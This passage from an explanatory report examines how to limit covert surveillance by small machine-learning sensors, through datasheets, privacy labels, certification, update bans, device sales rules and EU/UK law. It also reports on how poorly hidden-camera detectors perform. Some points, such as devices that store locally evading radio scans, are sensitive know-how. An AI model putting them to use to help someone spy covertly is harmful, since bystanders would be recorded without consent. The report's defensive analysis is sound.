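Stewart and colleagues also tested the finished device on volunteers, who stood at three distances from three identical sensors under several levels of light. Lighting made little difference, but performance fell sharply between three and five metres. The model's confidence was about 20% lower for people with darker skin. Only 13% of the volunteers, or about five people, were in the darkest group, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, buyers can learn from this test about a bias that the overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

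The example also shows why someone other than the maker should check a datasheet. The number of volunteers is 38, 39 or 40, depending on the passage. The main text gives distances of 1, 3 and 5 metres, while the datasheet gives 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5. The datasheet also states that the sensor complies with the GDPR, though no outside body had certified it. The researchers made these mistakes while trying to be open, and a company with something to hide could publish a much more misleading datasheet. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet depends on the maker's honesty and may be out of date after an update.

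Comparing products is difficult too. The commercial partner withheld details of its data and model to protect its intellectual property. Its sensor detects faces, while the researchers' sensor detects whole people, so a buyer can't simply compare their scores.

### Labels and the people who read them

Few shoppers will read a full datasheet. Stewart and colleagues also filled in a privacy and security label for their detector, using a design from Carnegie Mellon University. The label has a short summary for the packaging and a QR code linking to the details. They reported that the camera collects data continuously but stores and shares none of it, and that the device has no security updates or audits. They entered "Not disclosed" for encryption and for the handling of reported security flaws.

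Experiments suggest that such labels influence buyers. In 2021 Emami-Naeini and colleagues, who developed the Carnegie Mellon label, asked 1,371 people online about hypothetical purchases. Participants saw more risk in a device whose maker sold their data, and were more willing to buy one whose maker didn't keep or share it. But seeing more risk didn't always put them off buying. In a 2023 study by the same group, 180 people made choices that could cost them real money, and paid significantly more for devices with better privacy and security.

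These buyers were protecting themselves. A bystander never sees the packaging, and the buyer's interests may be opposed to the bystander's. For example, a man who wants to watch his former partner would see "no cloud storage" and "no user account" as reasons to buy the device.

### Certification by an outside body

Warden and colleagues want independent auditors to check privacy claims, and suggest developing standards with organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories, a US product-testing body. They also sketch an accuracy test in which a person detector faces a screen showing labelled pictures at a fixed distance. In 2023 Stewart and colleagues knew of no certification body or standard specifically for machine-learning sensors.

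Related schemes mostly test security, so a camera that keeps hackers out could earn a label even if its owner uses it to spy on a lodger. Singapore has run a four-level cybersecurity label since 2020, and approved laboratories test products for the top two levels. The US government planned a voluntary security label called the Cyber Trust Mark, but its lead administrator, UL Solutions, stepped down in December 2025.

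Certification can also attract untrustworthy companies. Edelman (2011) found that websites displaying a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards weren't strict enough to keep them out. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised, and the company settled.

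A certifier for sensors would therefore have to buy units from shops instead of relying on the supplier's samples. If 5% of the units on sale contain different software from the audited version, the chance that *n* randomly chosen units all match it is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls below 5% with 59 units, which would cost $885 at $15 each. Getting the supplier to let the certifier read the program on each chip is harder than buying the units.

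Large customers could demand such checks before signing a contract. The University of Waterloo, for example, might then have learned about the cameras in its snack machines before an error message revealed the software.

### No radio and no updates

An inspector can check some properties without reading any code, such as the absence of a radio in Warden and colleagues' sealed module. But the inspector has to look at the whole board, because a chip with no built-in radio can be paired with a separate one, as the STM32N6 is in the Stanford wildlife camera. Warden and colleagues also warn that a careless or dishonest maker could advertise a microphone as sealed when the rest of the product can read its output.

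Their ban on software updates keeps an audit valid and also protects against tampering with model updates. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores eleven kinds of attack on small recognition devices for severity. Such tampering shares the highest score, 7.5 out of 10, with intercepting and altering a device's communications. Many smaller chips have little memory to spare for TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic, but the ESP32 supports it, so the paper goes too far in arguing that these devices can't run it.

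The ban on updates also stops makers from fixing mistakes. If Stewart and colleagues' detector went on sale without updates, each unit would keep performing worse on darker skin. Accuracy can also fall over time, for example if people start wearing face masks that were rare in the training pictures. Replacing 100,000 modules at $15 each would cost $1.5 million, plus the labour to fit them, while a software update costs almost nothing per device.

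Warden and colleagues propose standard, interchangeable modules, which would let owners correct some faults without updates. If every person detector had the same plug and the same signal, an owner could replace a faulty one with a newer, separately audited module. A hospital or an office might do this, but the owner of a cheap lamp probably wouldn't bother, so updates may be the only realistic way to correct faults in consumer products. A supplier could then make the device accept only signed updates, publish each version for inspection and ask the owner to press a button before installing it. The button would protect the owner from unwanted changes by the supplier, but bystanders would still depend on the owner's decision.

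### How well people find hidden devices

Someone who suspects a hidden camera can't check its label. In *Sneaky Spy Devices and Defective Detectors*, Ceccio, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) tested eleven phone apps and a popular handheld detector that such a person could buy. They placed cameras, a microphone and location trackers in a room with few other electronics and took readings from 1, 5 and 10 feet away.

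Most of the apps relied on the phone's magnetometer, which measures magnetic fields. Readings often hovered around 150 to 160 microteslas and fluctuated unpredictably, while a hidden device changed them by at most two microteslas. They jumped only when the phone was within two centimetres of the device. The handheld detector's lens finder picked out many harmless shiny objects. Its radio scanner responded more consistently, but only while a device was transmitting. The apps seem little better three years later. Galperin and Grauer (2026), in *We Tested 20 Apps That Claim to Find Hidden Cameras*, called them confusing, often unreliable and sometimes useless.

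In a University College London study, *Usability Determines Safety for At-Risk Users* (Polamarasetty, Tanczer and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants used 19 detectors to search rooms for hidden devices. They missed 66.7% of the devices when searching without a detector and 58.8% when using one, according to Digital Camera World's *Hidden camera detectors miss nearly 60% of cameras*. Some participants became anxious after a false alarm and kept searching the same spot.

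Polamarasetty and colleagues found that tools that listed detected devices and gave clear next steps worked better than signal-strength meters, even when those tools sensed far less. But a tool that builds its list by scanning the Wi-Fi network can't include a device that never joins that network.

Of the 163 spy devices whose listings Ceccio and colleagues analysed, 58 stored everything locally and sent nothing, so a scan for transmissions would miss them. On-device recognition could make detection harder still, because a device that sends only "she is home" transmits far less than a camera that streams video. If it sends ten very short messages a day at random times, somebody who scans for ten minutes has about a 7% chance of catching one, whereas a streaming camera would be transmitting throughout the scan.

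Academic systems have the same weakness. With SnoopDog, the user alternates between standing still and doing jumping jacks while software looks for matching changes in Wi-Fi traffic. It works because a video stream grows when the picture changes. Ceccio and colleagues found a camera with it, but they had to tune it to the room. It can't detect a camera that saves to a memory card. *Analyzing Consumer IoT Traffic from Security and Privacy Perspectives* (2024), a survey, notes that cameras are harder to detect when they don't upload.

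A hidden camera can also be found by the reflections from its lens, even if it sends no radio signal. In *Hide-and-sweep*, Yun, Moon and colleagues (2026) put small lights in a phone case and switched them on in sequence, so the phone could record how reflections changed with the angle of the light. The parts cost under $7 and a sweep takes less than five seconds. The system was about 94% accurate on 12 objects with hidden cameras and 18 ordinary reflective ones. If it wrongly flags 6% of ordinary objects, and the errors are independent, a room with 20 such objects has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. A user could check the few flagged objects by hand, which is much easier than searching the whole room.

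Microphones have no lens to reflect light, but their electronics give off faint radio emissions, which Ramesh and colleagues used in 2022 to detect whether laptop microphones were on. Their prototype, TickTock, worked on 27 of 30 laptops but on only 21 of 40 other devices, such as phones and smart speakers, and it had to be very close to the device. *To See or Not to See* (2025) cites other approaches that detect a camera's heat or the way hidden electronics respond to millimetre-wave radio.

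Apps can detect some camera glasses by their radio signals, but the one described in IBTimes UK's *App Called Zuckoff Uses Bluetooth To Spot Nearby Meta Camera Glasses* (2026) can't detect whether the glasses are recording. On a crowded train, it may reveal only that somebody has a pair.

### Limits on sale and supply

Governments can ban disguised surveillance devices instead of leaving people to search for them. Germany prohibits making, selling or owning telecommunications equipment that looks like an everyday object and serves to secretly listen to or film people. In 2017 its network regulator applied this ban to My Friend Cayla, a talking doll whose unsecured Bluetooth connection let strangers nearby listen in, and told parents to destroy the dolls. The regulator applies the ban to devices that can transmit, so a camera hidden in a clock that only saves to a memory card may not be covered.

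US federal law bans making, selling or advertising devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. This covers some hidden microphones but not cameras that record no sound. It also doesn't cover general-purpose boards, because they have too many ordinary uses.

Bans on disguised devices and on advertising for covert surveillance would leave many devices on sale. In Ceccio and colleagues' survey of large US retailers, only 35 of the 163 devices were disguised as everyday objects, and sellers advertised 29% for some form of covert surveillance. Many of the others were small cameras or trackers with legitimate purposes, such as protecting a home or a car. The bans would still remove the products that most openly encourage abuse. At the time of the study, the three marketplaces that host outside sellers had no rule in their terms against covert spy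 devices. One retailer's search box completed "catch a cheater" with "spy devices car".

App stores have more control because they can remove an app or block a search term. Google's ban on face-identification apps for its glasses works this way. However, people can load a program onto a bare board without using an app store.

Model licences have a similar limit. InsightFace, a popular open-source face-recognition project, offers its trained models for non-commercial research only. A company that ignores this risks a lawsuit, but the project's developers can't see what a private person runs on an offline chip. The warning against non-consensual surveillance on Moonshine's model card also depends on users' goodwill.

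The knowledge is as widely available as the files. Janapa Reddi and colleagues report that more than 40,000 people from 170 countries enrolled in their open TinyML course in its first eight months. The course teaches ethics alongside engineering, which may help honest developers notice problems early. Restricting such courses now would deprive many students of useful training and do little to stop anyone who already has the material.

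### What EU and UK security laws cover

Since April 2024, Britain has banned easily guessable default passwords on connected consumer products. Manufacturers must also explain how to report security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. These rules apply to products that can connect to the internet or a network, so a camera that only writes to a memory card is probably exempt.

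The EU goes further for radio equipment. Since August 2025, many internet-connected devices, toys and wearables have needed safeguards for the personal data and privacy "of the user and of the subscriber". Someone filmed by a hidden camera is usually neither, so the rule protects the camera's owner from hackers but not the person being filmed.

Most duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply from 11 December 2027. The Act requires products to process only the data they need for their intended purpose, which could stop a supplier from collecting sound through a camera meant to count people. But if a camera's stated purpose is to recognise faces at a door, making face templates of visitors fits that purpose. The Act covers products sold in the course of business, not devices that people build for private use.

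The Act also conflicts with the idea of a sensor that nobody can update. Manufacturers must generally be able to fix security flaws through updates, and must support a product for at least five years unless people are likely to use it for less. The Act may cover a sealed module even if it has no radio, because products with an indirect data connection are included. The duties depend partly on a risk assessment, so the module's maker could argue that the risk is too low to need updates, but regulators haven't yet settled the point.

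### Honest suppliers, careless ones and determined abusers

| Measure | Honest supplier | Careless supplier | Determined abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or label | Can show buyers that its design is better | Has to test the device, if a law or customer demands the document | Can use it to choose a device without an account |
| Independent certification | Can prove its privacy claims | May learn of faults before the product goes on sale | Can buy an uncertified board |
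| No radio and no updates | Gives up the chance to fix faults | Can't add a harmful function later | Gets a device that is harder to find |
| Ban on disguised recorders | Loses little | Has to check what it lists for sale | Can put an ordinary board in a lamp |
| EU and UK security laws | Already does much of what they require | Has to fix weak passwords and handle reported flaws | Is largely unaffected when using a device privately |

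Compulsory rules can have the most effect on careless suppliers, because these companies sell to the public and have money to lose. Voluntary labels and certificates mainly reward companies that would have behaved well anyway.

Warden and colleagues concede that none of this stops a determined abuser. Electronics distributors will sell the modules cheaply to anyone, so sellers can't screen their customers. Anyone turned away could still take a module out of an ordinary household product. Warden and colleagues conclude that society will have to rely mainly on investigation and enforcement, as it does for other electronic parts with harmful uses.

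An enrolled face stored in a lamp can help an investigation only if someone finds the lamp, police think to check it, and they have a specialist who can get past the chip's locks. In the London trials, people missed more than half of the hidden devices even when they used a detector.
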